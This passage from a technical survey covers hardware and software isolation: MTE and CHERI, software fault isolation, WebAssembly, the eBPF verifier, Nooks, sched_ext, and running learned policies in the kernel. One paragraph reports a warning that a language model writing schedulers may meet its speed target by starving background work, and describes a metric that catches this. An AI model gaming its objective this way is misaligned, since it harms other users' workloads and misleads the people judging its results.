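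CHERI replaces ordinary pointers with *capabilities*. On Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, a capability is 128 bits long and contains an address, the bounds of the memory it covers and its permissions. An additional bit, which programs cannot set directly, records whether the capability is valid. The processor checks the address, bounds, permissions and validity bit on every access. A program can derive a new capability only from an existing one, and the new capability can never have more rights than the original. If the program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the validity bit.

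CHERI could stop the damage to the accounts page at two points. The runtime first wrote past the end of an array, which would cause a fault if the array's capability had tight bounds. If the array and the pointer beside it were fields of the same object, the compiler might have given them common bounds, and the overflow would succeed. But overwriting the pointer would invalidate it, so the processor would block the write to the accounts page through that pointer.

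CHERI always catches accesses outside an object's bounds. To catch accesses to freed memory, the operating system must find and cancel old capabilities, which the Linux version for Morello does not do. Neither MTE nor CHERI detects a program reading newly allocated memory before writing to it, which can expose the previous owner's data.

### Measurements on six databases

Meignan--Masson and colleagues adapted six databases to these extensions. They tested MTE on a commercial Arm server with 192 cores and CHERI on a four-core Morello board, comparing each protected version with an unprotected one on the same machine.

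| Database | Slowdown with MTE | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Redis, in-memory key-value store | 1% | 5% |
| LevelDB, key-value library, data in memory | 7% | 53% |
| LevelDB, data on disk | 1% | 48% |
| MySQL, transactional server | At most 6% | Could not be ported |
| SQLite, embedded database | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| DuckDB, analytical database | Within 5% on average | Only simple queries worked |
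| LadyBugDB, graph database | 9–14% | Negligible |

The reported overhead is about 10% for MTE and 20% to 60% for CHERI. Of the four databases that ran fully, only LevelDB fell within the CHERI range, so the range is a poor guide to any particular database. LevelDB holds recent writes in a structure full of pointers, and CHERI doubles the size of every pointer. CHERI also increased the memory use of Redis and LevelDB by up to 66%. Systems that link their data mostly with integers had little or no overhead.

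MTE mainly slows writes, because the tested processor has to fetch a memory block's tag before writing to it. One DuckDB query took 55% longer, while the median slowdown for the others was 2%, so an average can hide individual slow cases.

The effort of adapting software may matter as much as speed. MTE required only 56 new lines of code in MySQL, which has about four million. MySQL could not run under full CHERI protection because it depends on OpenSSL, an encryption library that nobody had adapted. A neural network's runtime would probably have the same problem because it depends on many layers of libraries. CHERI is also available only on research hardware, while MTE is already in commercial processors.

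### Catching a bad pointer and limiting a component

These database tests measured *memory safety*, which means catching a program when it misuses a pointer. Isolation means limiting what a component can reach even when its pointers are valid. If the server gives a plug-in a valid pointer to a cached page, the plug-in can change a balance on that page, and neither MTE nor CHERI will stop the write.

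When MTE or CHERI catches a memory error, the fault by default ends the process in which it occurs, and PostgreSQL then restarts. Both would thus often turn silent corruption into a crash. Keeping the service running requires either putting the runtime in a separate process or having a tested way to abandon the failed call and clean up after it.

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) alone cannot confine hostile code, because an attacker can change the tag in a pointer. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues had the compiler insert an instruction that sets each pointer's tag to the component's own tag before the pointer is used. This slowed benchmark programs by 20% on average, compared with 18% for software fault isolation, which confines code by rewriting it and needs no tags. They estimate that the slowdown would fall to about 2% if future processors kept the tag in a protected register.

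CHERI can isolate a component if the core gives it only the capabilities it needs. Chen and colleagues gave each component one capability that bounded all its ordinary accesses, and separate ones for any shared buffers. The component could enter other code only at fixed starting points, through *sealed* capabilities that it could not alter. In a test on a chain of network functions handling packets in batches of 32, this added only 1% overhead.

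Capabilities are hard to revoke because a component can store a copy and use it after returning the buffer. When Chen and colleagues added code to track and cancel such copies, the overhead rose to 11%. In the same kind of test, the overhead was about 8% for protection keys with large batches, about 15% for MTE and about 35% for software isolation, largely because it had to copy the packets. A planner can avoid this problem by copying the query's conditions into a small buffer for the model, so that a leftover capability gives access only to old conditions and never to a table page.

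The table below compares the mechanisms. The cycle counts come from different machines and cover different parts of a crossing, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Mechanism | Granularity | Crossing cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings on x86 | Kernel or user mode, set for each page | One system call | User code cannot touch the kernel's pages; no separation within user mode |
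| Separate process | 4-kilobyte page | At least 771 cycles on Intel or 818 on Arm, plus any copying | The component reaches only its own and shared pages, if the kernel is sound |
| Virtual machine | A whole guest system, mapped by page | Usually more than between processes | Holds even if the guest kernel is hostile, provided the hypervisor is sound |
| Separation kernel | Fixed partition | Depends on the hardware and kernel | Information flows only through declared channels, if the proof covers the real machine |
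| Protection keys | 4-kilobyte page, 16 keys | 18–49 cycles for each register write, around 240 for a full call | Stops stray reads and writes; stops hostile code only with added control over jumps and system calls |
| TME-Box | 64 bytes to a page, up to 32,768 domains | No kernel entry; 5.2–9.7% slower execution | Detects use of the wrong key, if the compiler is correct |
| MTE | 16 bytes, 16 tags | No domains of its own, so no crossing | Catches most heap errors, 88–89% in tests; does not confine hostile code |
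| CHERI | Single object | 142 cycles to pass a buffer and cancel one stored copy of its capability | Always enforces bounds; isolates components if the core limits their capabilities |

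## How can software confine code that shares the core's memory?

*Software fault isolation* can prevent a model's runtime from writing to the buffer pool while it runs inside the server's process, even on a processor without protection keys, tags or capabilities. A compiler or similar tool rewrites the runtime's machine code so that it cannot write or jump outside its own memory region. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) developed the method in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* for systems such as POSTGRES, the research database that became PostgreSQL. POSTGRES users could add data types written in C, which the server loaded into its own process.

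### Checking or changing the address

The system gives the extension one segment of the address space for code and another for data, so that the extension cannot overwrite its own instructions. All addresses in a segment start with the same bits. For example, if the data segment runs from 0x2A000000 to 0x2AFFFFFF, every address in it starts with 0x2A.

Most instructions need no change, because the tool can determine in advance where they will write or jump. The unsafe ones take their target from a register (a storage slot inside the processor), so the tool can't determine the target before the program runs. Writes through pointers and returns from functions usually work this way.

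Suppose a damaged pointer in the runtime contains 0x10001234, an address in the cached page of customer accounts. One version of the method, *segment matching*, inserts four instructions before each unsafe write. They copy the address into a register, shift it right until only the leading 10 remains, compare that with 2A, and stop the program if the two differ. The error handler can then report which instruction caused the error.

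*Address sandboxing* needs only two instructions, because it changes the address without checking it. The first clears the leading bits, which turns 0x10001234 into 0x00001234. The second inserts the segment's bits, which produces 0x2A001234, and the runtime writes there. The runtime damages only its own memory and not the accounts page, but nothing reports the error. If 0x2A001234 holds one of the network's weights, the network may return wrong row counts from then on. Segment matching is therefore more useful during development, though address sandboxing is faster in production.

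### Why the inserted code needs its own registers

These instructions would be useless if the extension could jump past them. A jump through a register can land on any instruction in the code segment, including the write itself. If the write took its address from an ordinary register, hostile code could put 0x10001234 in that register and jump straight to the write.

Wahbe and colleagues prevent this with *dedicated registers*, which only the inserted instructions may change. Every unsafe write takes its address from one of these registers, so the address is valid even if the extension jumps directly to the write. Jumping to the second sandboxing instruction is also harmless, because that instruction sets bits that already have the right values.

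Address sandboxing uses five dedicated registers: one for the mask that clears the leading bits, two for the identifiers of the code and data segments, and two for the resulting addresses. Processors of the time typically had at least 32 registers. Reserving these five so that the compiler could not use them slowed programs by an average of 0.4% on a DECstation 5000/240, one of the two test machines.

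The server does not have to trust the compiler that inserted the instructions, because a verifier checks each extension when the server loads it. The verifier finds every place where the code changes a dedicated register and checks that the register holds a valid address before the extension can use it. If this check fails, the verifier rejects the extension. In TME-Box, by contrast, the compiler is part of the trusted computing base.

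An extension could also do damage through the operating system, for example by closing a file that the server needs. The tool therefore replaces each system call with a call to trusted code, which decides whether to allow it.

The basic method doesn't restrict reads, so in Lefeuvre and colleagues' terms it provides integrity but not confidentiality. A hostile runtime could read account balances from the buffer pool and encode them in the row counts it returns. Wahbe and colleagues also tested a version that confines reads, which raised the average slowdown on the DECstation from 4.3% to 21.8%.

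### The POSTGRES experiment

An extension can leave its segment only through a table of jumps that it cannot modify. Each jump leads to a short piece of trusted code that copies the arguments, saves registers and switches to another stack. On the DECstation, this crossing took 1.11 to 2.83 microseconds, depending on how many registers it had to save. An ordinary function call took 0.10 microseconds, and sending one byte to another process and back through a pipe took 204.72 microseconds.

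Wahbe and colleagues tested the method with Sequoia 2000, a set of database queries typical of climate research. Four of its eleven queries used polygon types defined in extension code. The researchers sandboxed that code and left the rest of POSTGRES unchanged.

| Query | Crossings | Measured overhead, software isolation | Estimated overhead, separate address spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60,989 | 1.7% | 18.6% |
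| 7 | 121,986 | 1.8% | 38.6% |
| 8 | 121,978 | 2.7% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 1,427,024 | 5.7% | 31.9% |

The last column is an estimate based on the number of crossings and the time for a pipe. Nobody ran these queries with the extension in a separate process.

The estimate also depends heavily on how slow pipes were. Wahbe and colleagues report that a call to another address space in Spring, a research operating system, took 73 times as long as an ordinary function call, though on a different computer. At that ratio, such a call would take about 7.3 microseconds on the DECstation. Substituting this for the pipe time reduces the estimated overheads to between 0.7% and 1.4%, less than software isolation added. The experiment therefore shows that software isolation added little overhead to these queries, but its large advantage was over pipes, which were unusually slow.

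### When is software isolation faster?

Software isolation slows down the extension all the time in order to make crossings faster. Wahbe and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula:

savings = (1 − *r*)*t*c − *h*·*t*d

- *t*c is the fraction of running time spent on crossings with the hardware mechanism.
- *t*d is the fraction spent in the less trusted code.
- *h* is the slowdown of that code after rewriting.
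- *r* is the time for a software crossing divided by the time for a hardware crossing.

Suppose a program under hardware isolation spends 10% of its time on crossings and the other 90% in an extension that rewriting slows by 4.3%. Rewriting adds 0.043 × 0.90 = 0.0387 of the original running time. If a software crossing takes *r* times as long as a hardware crossing, faster crossings save (1 − *r*) × 0.10. The two amounts are equal when *r* = 0.613, so software isolation is faster only if its crossing takes less than about 61% as long as the hardware crossing. A software crossing of 1.11 microseconds would break even with a hardware crossing of about 1.8 microseconds.

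Newer processors have changed both *h* and *r*. *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) describes LFI, a system that confines reads as well as writes and jumps, and slows code by about 7%. On 64-bit Arm processors, a single instruction can add the lower half of a pointer to the sandbox's starting address and access the result, so many reads and writes need no extra instruction. According to *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025), the verifier that checks the rewritten code has only about 400 lines. LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, now includes LFI in its documentation.

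On a Pixel 7 phone, Yedidia and Garfinkel measured 74 cycles for an LFI call and 15,770 for a switch between processes, so *r* is about 0.005. At that ratio, a faster software crossing would hardly change the result, which depends mostly on *h*. If a program spends all its time either crossing or in the extension, LFI is faster once crossings take more than about 6.6% of the time. If the switch between processes took only 818 cycles, as in the optimised Arm implementation that Chen, Li and colleagues measured, *r* would be 74/818, or about 0.09, and the threshold would rise only to 7.1%. If rewriting also slowed the code by 18%, as in their tests, the threshold would be 16.5%.

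A row estimator spends most of its time evaluating the network. Switching to another process and back takes about 13.6 microseconds on the Pixel, at 6.8 microseconds per switch. LFI's 7% slowdown adds the same 13.6 microseconds when the network runs for 194 microseconds. By this rough calculation, LFI is faster than a separate process unless the network needs more than about 0.2 milliseconds per call.

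### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is the most widely used descendant of software fault isolation. Browser vendors introduced it in 2017 as a portable format for fast code on web pages, and some databases now accept extensions written in it. A developer compiles a program to instructions for an imaginary machine, and a runtime on the user's computer translates them into native code or interprets them.

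An earlier system, Google's Native Client, ran native code in the browser and checked it before execution. *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures* reports average slowdowns below 5% on Arm and 7% on 64-bit x86 when writes and jumps are confined to the sandbox. On 64-bit x86, a write outside the sandbox wrapped around to an address inside it, much as in the 1993 design. WebAssembly instead requires the program to stop on such an access.

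*Segue & ColorGuard* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) explains how runtimes usually keep a sandboxed program within its own memory without checking each address. The runtime reserves 8 gigabytes of address space for each sandbox. The first 4 gigabytes are for the program's *linear memory*, which holds all its ordinary data, and the other 4 are a guard region with no memory behind it. Each read or write adds two 32-bit numbers, each below 4 gigabytes, so their sum is always below 8 gigabytes. The runtime then adds the sandbox's starting address. The result always falls in the linear memory or in the guard region, where the processor reports a fault.

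A model in such a sandbox therefore cannot address the accounts page. It can still corrupt its own data, because a write past the end of an array often lands elsewhere in its linear memory and causes no fault. If a write reaches the guard region, the runtime can end the call and the planner can use its own statistics instead.

Reserving so much address space limits the number of sandboxes. A program on a typical 64-bit x86 processor has 2⁴⁷ bytes of address space, enough for 16,384 sandboxes of 8 gigabytes each. Services that start a sandbox for every web request can reach that limit. Narayan and colleagues raised the number that fit in one process from 14,582 to 218,716 by using memory protection keys to place other sandboxes in the reserved but unused space. Entering or leaving a sandbox then took about 52 nanoseconds instead of 30.

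WebAssembly's slowdown varies widely. Firefox has used WebAssembly on all platforms since December 2021 to confine libraries for tasks such as drawing fonts and checking spelling. In tests by Narayan and colleagues, font rendering took 264 milliseconds without a sandbox and 356 with one. Keeping the sandbox's starting address in a special x86 register reduced the sandboxed time to 287 milliseconds, about 9% slower than without a sandbox. Yedidia and Garfinkel report a 37.5% slowdown on the SPEC 2017 benchmarks on Arm for a tool that translates WebAssembly into C.

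Even the same benchmark can give opposite results. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) found WebAssembly 23.6% slower than native code on PolyBench, a set of numerical programs, when run on an Arm-based Nvidia board. Narayan and colleagues ran PolyBench with the same WebAssembly runtime on an Intel desktop and found it 6% faster than native code on average. WebAssembly's pointers are half the usual size, so more data fits in the processor's cache, which may explain some of the faster results.

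Programs in languages with automatic memory management tend to slow down more. In *A Snapshot of the Performance of Wasm Backends for Managed Languages*, Serrano and Findler (2025) found average slowdowns from 1.4 times for the best implementations to more than 8 times for the worst. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) reports published results for microcontrollers from 1.14 to 36 times native running time, with interpreters usually above 10 times.

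Vandenberghe and colleagues also ran a neural network, the image classifier MobileNetV2, which took 1.9 times as long in WebAssembly as in native code on Linux. This may be partly because WebAssembly has limited support for instructions that process several numbers at once, which neural networks use heavily. With this slowdown and the Pixel's switching times, a separate process would be faster for any network that needs more than about 15 microseconds per call.

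A WebAssembly program can avoid the slowdown by having its host run the model, through an interface called wasi-nn. The host can then use a fast native runtime and perhaps a graphics processor. But that runtime runs outside the sandbox, so a bug in it can again damage the host's memory.

The WebAssembly runtime is part of the trusted computing base. In Wasmtime, a runtime that several cloud companies use, the most common source of published vulnerabilities is a mismatch between the memory layout and the compiler's assumptions about it. Narayan and colleagues formally verified 133 lines of Wasmtime's memory allocator after review and extensive automated testing, and still found one bug and four missing safety checks. Wasmtime did not yet call the allocator with values that would have made the missing checks matter.

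### The eBPF verifier

Linux confines some kernel extensions, those written in eBPF, by analysing them before they run. eBPF is a simple instruction format that began as a way to filter network packets. Administrators now also use it to trace the system and, through sched_ext, to replace the processor scheduler. When someone loads a program, the kernel's *verifier* examines the paths it could take and rejects it unless they all appear safe. A compiler in the kernel then translates the accepted program into native code.

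According to *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the verifier checks that the program accesses only memory the kernel has given it and treats each piece of data as the right type. It also checks that the program releases every lock or other resource it acquires, stays within the kernel's small stack, and finishes. The program can request kernel services only through about 200 *helper functions*.

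The verifier does not run the program on every possible input. For each register, it tracks the range of values the register might hold and which bits it knows for certain. This is fast, but it loses relationships between registers. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which a program records two stack traces, lists of the functions active at a given moment, in one 800-byte buffer:

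1. The first trace takes up some number of bytes, *u*, between 0 and 800.
2. The second trace starts at position *u* and may use the remaining 800 − *u* bytes.
3. The verifier records that the starting position is between 0 and 800, and separately that the length is between 0 and 800.
4. It adds the two upper limits, concludes that the second trace could end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

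The program is safe, because *u* + (800 − *u*) is always 800. The verifier no longer tracks that both numbers depend on the same *u*.

Jia and colleagues found 72 code changes in popular eBPF projects that developers made only because the verifier rejected safe programs. Developers split a large program into smaller ones in 27 cases, and in 22 they rewrote the source so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier would accept. Nine changes worked around bugs in the verifier. One project that stores frequently requested data in the kernel needed seven eBPF programs for a job that two could have done. The verifier also examines only a limited number of instructions, so it suits a short decision rule much better than the runtime of a neural network.

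### Unsafe programs that pass

Priya (2025), in *BeePL*, notes that studies have found the verifier rejecting safe programs, which is inconvenient, and accepting unsafe ones, which can compromise the whole kernel. The verifier is a large piece of code in the trusted computing base, and its analysis has to match both what the native-code compiler produces and what the helper functions do.

*Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that the verifier accepts. In the worst real example, a program copied about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory into user space for every file name it handled. The verifier could check that the copy fitted its destination, but not whether it ran past the end of the file name. Using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, Heimdall found and fixed nine bugs in existing programs, and developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them.

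Even a perfect verifier could not protect the kernel from a valid call to a faulty helper function. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) studied kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public vulnerability records. They found that most of the flaws were in the code that supports eBPF programs while they run, such as helper functions and shared data structures, rather than in the verifier or the compiler. Common causes included tasks interfering with one another and the kernel using objects it had already freed.

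Linux developers have largely given up on letting unprivileged users load eBPF programs. According to Jia and colleagues, eBPF is used in practice to prevent mistakes that crash or hang the kernel, not to confine hostile programs. An administrator who loads an eBPF program from a stranger therefore relies on a stronger guarantee than eBPF is meant to provide.

### Safe languages, proofs and run-time checks

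A programming language can also prevent stray writes if its compiler rejects code that might make them. Wahbe and colleagues cite Pilot, an operating system for personal computers in which all software was written in Mesa, a strictly typed language, and shared one address space. They object that this approach rules out C and C++, and that programmers often use loopholes even in safe languages. Both objections apply to a model's runtime, which includes many C++ libraries.

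Kernel extensions are smaller, so rewriting them is more practical. Jia and colleagues replace the eBPF verifier with the compiler for Rust, a language whose safe subset rules out most memory errors. Their system, Rex, bars extensions from using unsafe Rust and gives them a safe interface to the kernel. Some properties still need checks at run time, so Rex monitors the stack, stops extensions that run too long, and releases their resources if they fail. Rex extensions ran about as fast as eBPF ones, but the kernel's safety depends on the Rust compiler and Rex's own code being correct.

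*Slaying the BPF Verifier* (Gattani, 2026), a Google talk proposal for the October Linux Plumbers Conference, describes a version of Rex that moves more of these checks into the compiler. Google tried it with ghOSt, a system for custom processor schedulers. It is still unclear whether Linux will adopt it. Priya takes a similar approach with BeePL, a language for eBPF. Its type system is formally proven to ensure that programs passing its checks are memory-safe and always finish.

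Another approach keeps the verifier and lets the developer supply a proof when the verifier cannot decide whether a program is safe. For the stack-trace program, software outside the kernel would prove that the second trace always ends by byte 800, and the kernel would only check the proof. Cai and colleagues examined the checker in one such system, the eBPF Certificate Framework, and found 13 bugs in about 5,000 lines of C. The checker skipped some proof steps, and a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

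They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and formally proved that it accepts only valid proofs, makes no memory errors and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. It was 1.3 times as fast as the original checker. The guarantee still depends on the Linux verifier giving Keel the right statement to prove, and on the C compiler translating Keel correctly.

Other designs limit the damage from the verifier's mistakes while the program runs. In *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, Sun and Su (2025) enforce the verifier's conclusions with checks at run time. If the verifier has concluded that a value is at most 800, a check can catch a larger value before the program uses it. Their prototype made the trusted code 4.5 times smaller and slowed programs by 1.2% on average.

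KFlex, which Jia and colleagues discuss, adds software fault isolation to eBPF but keeps most of the verifier. Hardware can also isolate eBPF programs. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) cites HIVE, a 2024 design by Zhang, Wu and colleagues that does this with features of 64-bit Arm processors. With such isolation, a program that the verifier wrongly accepts still cannot write directly to the rest of the kernel's memory, though it can call any helper function the kernel allows.

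## How do operating systems isolate extensions and learned policies?

Software fault isolation and the eBPF verifier confine code that runs inside a larger program or kernel. Operating system designers also choose how much code runs in kernel mode. In a *monolithic kernel* such as Linux, the scheduler, file systems, network code and device drivers all share one protection domain. A *microkernel* keeps only a few functions in kernel mode, such as scheduling and passing messages, and runs file systems and drivers as ordinary processes.

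An application on Linux can read a file with one system call, because the file system inside the kernel can call the disk driver as a function. On a microkernel, the application sends a message to the file system's process, which sends another to the driver's process, and the replies return the same way. Because the driver runs in its own process, a stray write in the driver can crash only that process.

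A microkernel also has a much smaller trusted computing base, as Lim and colleagues point out, and researchers have formally verified one, seL4. But crossings take time, especially with fast devices such as network cards. In *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems*, Swift, Bershad and Levy (2003) wrote that performance concerns had kept microkernels out of mainstream systems, and that isolating a failed service does not restore it. On Mach, an early microkernel, restarting a service often meant rebooting the machine.

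Microkernels have since found narrower uses, for example in the security processor of Apple devices. Lim and colleagues expect most computers to keep their monolithic kernels for the foreseeable future. Many researchers therefore try to divide an existing kernel into compartments.

### Nooks

Swift and colleagues built a system called Nooks to isolate drivers in Linux. At the time, drivers caused 85% of reported failures in Windows XP, and coding errors were seven times as frequent in Linux drivers as in the rest of the kernel. Nooks was meant to run existing drivers without changes and to prevent most of the crashes they caused. It was designed for drivers that contain mistakes but are not malicious.

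Nooks still runs each extension in kernel mode, but gives it its own copy of the kernel's page table, which lets the extension read all kernel memory but write only to its own heap, its stacks and the input/output buffers it is using. A stray write to a kernel table causes a fault.

Drivers also have legitimate reasons to change kernel data, and they call many kernel functions. Nooks puts a piece of checking code, called a *wrapper*, in front of each of these functions. When a driver changes a kernel object and passes it to a kernel function, the call goes as follows:

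1. The driver calls the wrapper, which looks to it like the kernel function.
2. Nooks saves the driver's registers and switches to the kernel's page table and a kernel stack.
3. The wrapper checks that the pointers it received are valid. The driver has been working on a private copy of the object, so the wrapper copies the changes into the kernel's version.
4. The wrapper calls the real function, and Nooks then switches back to the driver's domain.

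Calls from the kernel to the driver pass through similar wrappers. Swift and colleagues needed 248 wrappers to cover 463 functions, and the wrappers made up more than half of Nooks' 22,000 lines of code. For each wrapper, they had to work out by hand which arguments a function may change and how long those arguments stay in use.

An *object tracker* records the address of every kernel object that an extension is using. It covers 43 types of object, such as timers and memory pages, and has a routine for releasing each type. The kernel needs this record to find the objects it must clean up after a failure.

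Recovery begins when the processor reports a fault, a wrapper finds a bad argument, or a user or program requests it. Nooks stops the extension and disables interrupts from its device. It then releases the objects on the tracker's list, unloads the extension, and loads and starts a fresh copy. Memory that the device might still be writing to stays reserved until the new driver has reset the device.

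### What the fault-injection tests found

Swift and colleagues tested Nooks by damaging five extensions: a sound driver, two network drivers, the VFAT file system and a web server that ran inside the kernel. In each of 2,000 trials, a program inserted five random errors into one extension, imitating common mistakes such as uninitialised variables and inverted conditions. The researchers ran every trial twice with the same errors, once with isolation and once without.

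Linux crashed in 317 trials without Nooks's isolation and in 4 with it. Those four crashes were deadlocks, in which tasks wait for one another forever. Nooks also reduced the number of failures that disabled an extension without crashing Linux, from 512 to 212. It missed the rest because they caused no fault that the processor could report. For example, a network card might stop sending packets.

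The file system was much harder to recover. In 90% of VFAT recoveries, files or directories were lost or damaged. Nooks had cleaned up the kernel's memory, but the abrupt restart interrupted changes that were only partly on disk. Making Nooks write the cached data to disk before releasing the file system's resources reduced the share to 10%. A learned policy that only gives advice is easier to restart, because it has no half-finished changes to stored data.

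The inserted errors were artificial, so the 99% reduction in crashes may not carry over to real bugs. Nooks did recover from every bug that the researchers inserted by hand, which were of types that Linux developers often reported, but there were only a few.

The slowdown depended on how often control crossed between the kernel and the extension, and on how busy the processor already was.

| Workload | Isolated extension | Crossings per second | Performance relative to ordinary Linux |
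|---|---|---|---|
| Playing music | Sound driver | 150 | 100% |
| Serving varied web pages | Network driver | 1,960 | 97% |
| Receiving a data stream | Network driver | 8,923 | 92% |
| Unpacking and compiling Linux | VFAT file system | 22,653 | 78% |
| Sending a data stream | Network driver | 60,352 | 91% |
| Serving one small web page | Kernel web server | 61,183 | 44% |

Sending data needed about as many crossings as serving the small page, but without Nooks it kept the processor only 21% busy, which left room for the extra work. The web server was already using almost all of the processor's time. Much of the overhead arose because the Pentium 4 discarded its cached address translations whenever Nooks changed page tables. In the compiling test, Linux spent 167 seconds in kernel mode, 127 of them handling missing translations, compared with 5.5 seconds handling them without Nooks.

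Nooks did not protect against hostile code, because an extension in kernel mode could load a different page table. It also did not restrict direct memory access by devices, because doing so required hardware that most PCs lacked. An extension could still loop forever, read any kernel data, or return a wrong result, such as a packet that was one byte short. Nooks could recover only extensions that it could safely stop and restart.

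### Replacing the Linux scheduler

Linux now lets administrators replace one important policy, the choice of which task runs next on each processor core. They load a scheduler written in eBPF through a framework called sched_ext, which has been in the main Linux kernel since version 6.12, according to *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025). The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* explains how the kernel and the loaded scheduler divide the work:

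1. The eBPF verifier checks the scheduler. If it passes, the kernel normally puts all ordinary tasks under its control. Tasks in higher-priority classes stay outside it.
2. When a task wakes up, the scheduler suggests a core. If the task is not allowed to run there, the kernel ignores the suggestion and picks another core.
3. The scheduler places the task in a queue.
4. When a core becomes free, the kernel looks for a task in that core's own queue and then in a shared queue. If both are empty, it asks the scheduler for one.

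The kernel removes the scheduler and returns every task to the default scheduler if it detects an error, if a task that is ready to run waits too long, if the program that loaded the scheduler ends, or if an administrator presses a special key combination. During the change, the kernel runs tasks in turn, for 5 milliseconds each by default. This fallback is reliable partly because the kernel keeps its own record of the tasks, so it can recover them without relying on the failed scheduler.

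According to the sched_ext documentation, the system keeps its integrity whatever the loaded scheduler does. A bad scheduler should therefore be unable to corrupt kernel memory, leave a task waiting forever or prevent its own removal. This guarantee depends on the verifier, the helper functions and sched_ext itself being correct, and researchers have found bugs in the verifier and the helper functions. The guarantee also doesn't cover speed, so a scheduler can run a database just often enough to avoid removal and still make every query slow.

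### Schedulers written by language models

Language models can now write these schedulers. The model runs beforehand, and only the finished program enters the kernel, so the verifier can check it like any other extension.

Early attempts to generate schedulers often gave poor results. In *Towards Agentic OS* (2025), generating a basic one without special tools took 33 minutes, cost $6 and often made the system slower. In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added a fixed program structure, automatic repair of rejected code and repeated testing. Across 120 combinations of machine, main program and competing background work, their schedulers improved the main program's performance over Linux's default by 26.5% on average and by up to 87.3%. The schedulers passed the verifier and stayed stable throughout the tests without anyone editing their source code.

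Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told only to speed up the main program may do so by starving everything else. They therefore also measure the shortfall in background work:

*V* = max(0, (*ρT*₀ − *T*) / *T*₀)

- *T*₀ is the amount of background work completed per second under the default scheduler.
- *T* is the amount completed under the new one.
- *ρ* is the share that the new scheduler has to preserve.

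Suppose a background job completes 1,000 operations per second under the default scheduler and has to keep 85% of that. If a new scheduler allows only 700, then *V* = (850 − 700) / 1,000 = 0.15. The system accepts a scheduler only if *V* is zero and the main program meets its own target. This rule catches starvation too mild for the kernel to detect, but only for background work that the tests include.

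### Where can a learned policy run?

A learned policy is harder to confine than a finished scheduler, because the model has to make predictions while the system runs. LinnOS, a research system, uses a neural network to predict which disk requests will be slow, so that the kernel can send them to another drive. Each prediction has to take much less time than it saves.

**Inside the kernel.** Running the network as native kernel code avoids crossings between the kernel and user space, but provides no isolation. Fingler, Tarte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Machine Learning-Assisted Kernel with LAKE*, measured about 15 microseconds per prediction for LinnOS's small network on an ordinary processor. Kernel code normally cannot use floating-point arithmetic, which most models depend on, so programmers have to enable it around each calculation. Moving large libraries such as TensorFlow into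 the kernel is impractical.

**In a verified program.** A small model can also run in the kernel as an eBPF program, although eBPF has no floating-point arithmetic. *Empowering machine-learning assisted kernel decisions with eBPFML* (Sodhi, Liargkovas and Kaffes, 2025) estimates that a decision tree, which makes a series of yes-or-no comparisons, runs in hundreds of nanoseconds, and a small neural network in a few microseconds.

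Sodhi and colleagues propose adding helper functions for multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network. These could use the matrix hardware in recent Intel processors, which ran one disk-request model 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as ordinary instructions. But the helpers would be trusted code, and the kernel would have to save the matrix hardware's registers whenever it switched tasks, and a mistake in doing so could corrupt data.

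The model can also run **in user space**, as an ordinary process that exchanges data with a small piece of kernel code called a *proxy*. This gives the model the usual isolation of a separate process and lets it use floating-point arithmetic, standard libraries and graphics processors (GPUs), but each exchange takes time.

Designers can also combine these options. *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (Dubeyko, 2026) describes LiteFlow, a system for managing network traffic that makes predictions in the kernel and adjusts the model in user space. This keeps slow training out of the kernel but leaves the prediction code inside it.

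### LAKE and the proposed Linux library

LAKE gives kernel code access to a GPU through a process called lakeD. The kernel cannot use the GPU maker's library directly, so LAKE provides kernel functions with the same names as the library's. Each function packs its arguments into a message, sends it to lakeD and waits. lakeD calls the matching library function and returns the result. Larger blocks of data go through memory that the kernel and lakeD share.

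Fingler and colleagues found that exchanging a message of up to 4 kilobytes took about 28 to 33 microseconds. That is about twice as long as one prediction on the CPU, so LAKE is faster only when it handles several requests together. Suppose a disk request arrives every 4 microseconds. Eight separate predictions on the CPU take about 120 microseconds. With LAKE, the eighth request arrives 28 microseconds after the first, and predicting all eight together on the GPU takes another 58, for a total of 86 microseconds.

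Even a fast prediction can take more time than it saves. Fingler and colleagues imitated the workloads from the original LinnOS study on newer drives. These drives were so fast that running the network increased the average read time on either type of processor. The network helped only when they combined several heavier workloads that put uneven demands on the drives.

If lakeD crashes, the kernel's private memory is safe, but the kernel code that called lakeD is still waiting for a reply. Fingler and colleagues describe no time limit for this wait, and their experiments measure performance, not recovery from crashes. LAKE can switch to the CPU when the GPU is busy or there are too few requests, but in their example the code that makes this choice first gets the GPU's load from lakeD, so it might get stuck too. A kernel developer who uses LAKE should therefore add a time limit and a fallback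 that doesn't depend on lakeD.

lakeD also runs as root, the most privileged user account, and LAKE treats it as trusted. On an ordinary Linux system, an attacker who took control of it could use root's rights to load code into the kernel. Fingler and colleagues suggest putting lakeD in a sandbox and restricting its system calls, which would make the separation much more useful against attacks.

Dubeyko's proposal, published in March 2026, is a general library for connecting Linux subsystems to models in user space. A proxy in the kernel publishes data through a special file or device. The model trains on this data and sends back recommendations, such as a better configuration. The proxy then measures whether they help and chooses how far to rely on them:

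- In learning mode, it tries the recommendations on some operations.
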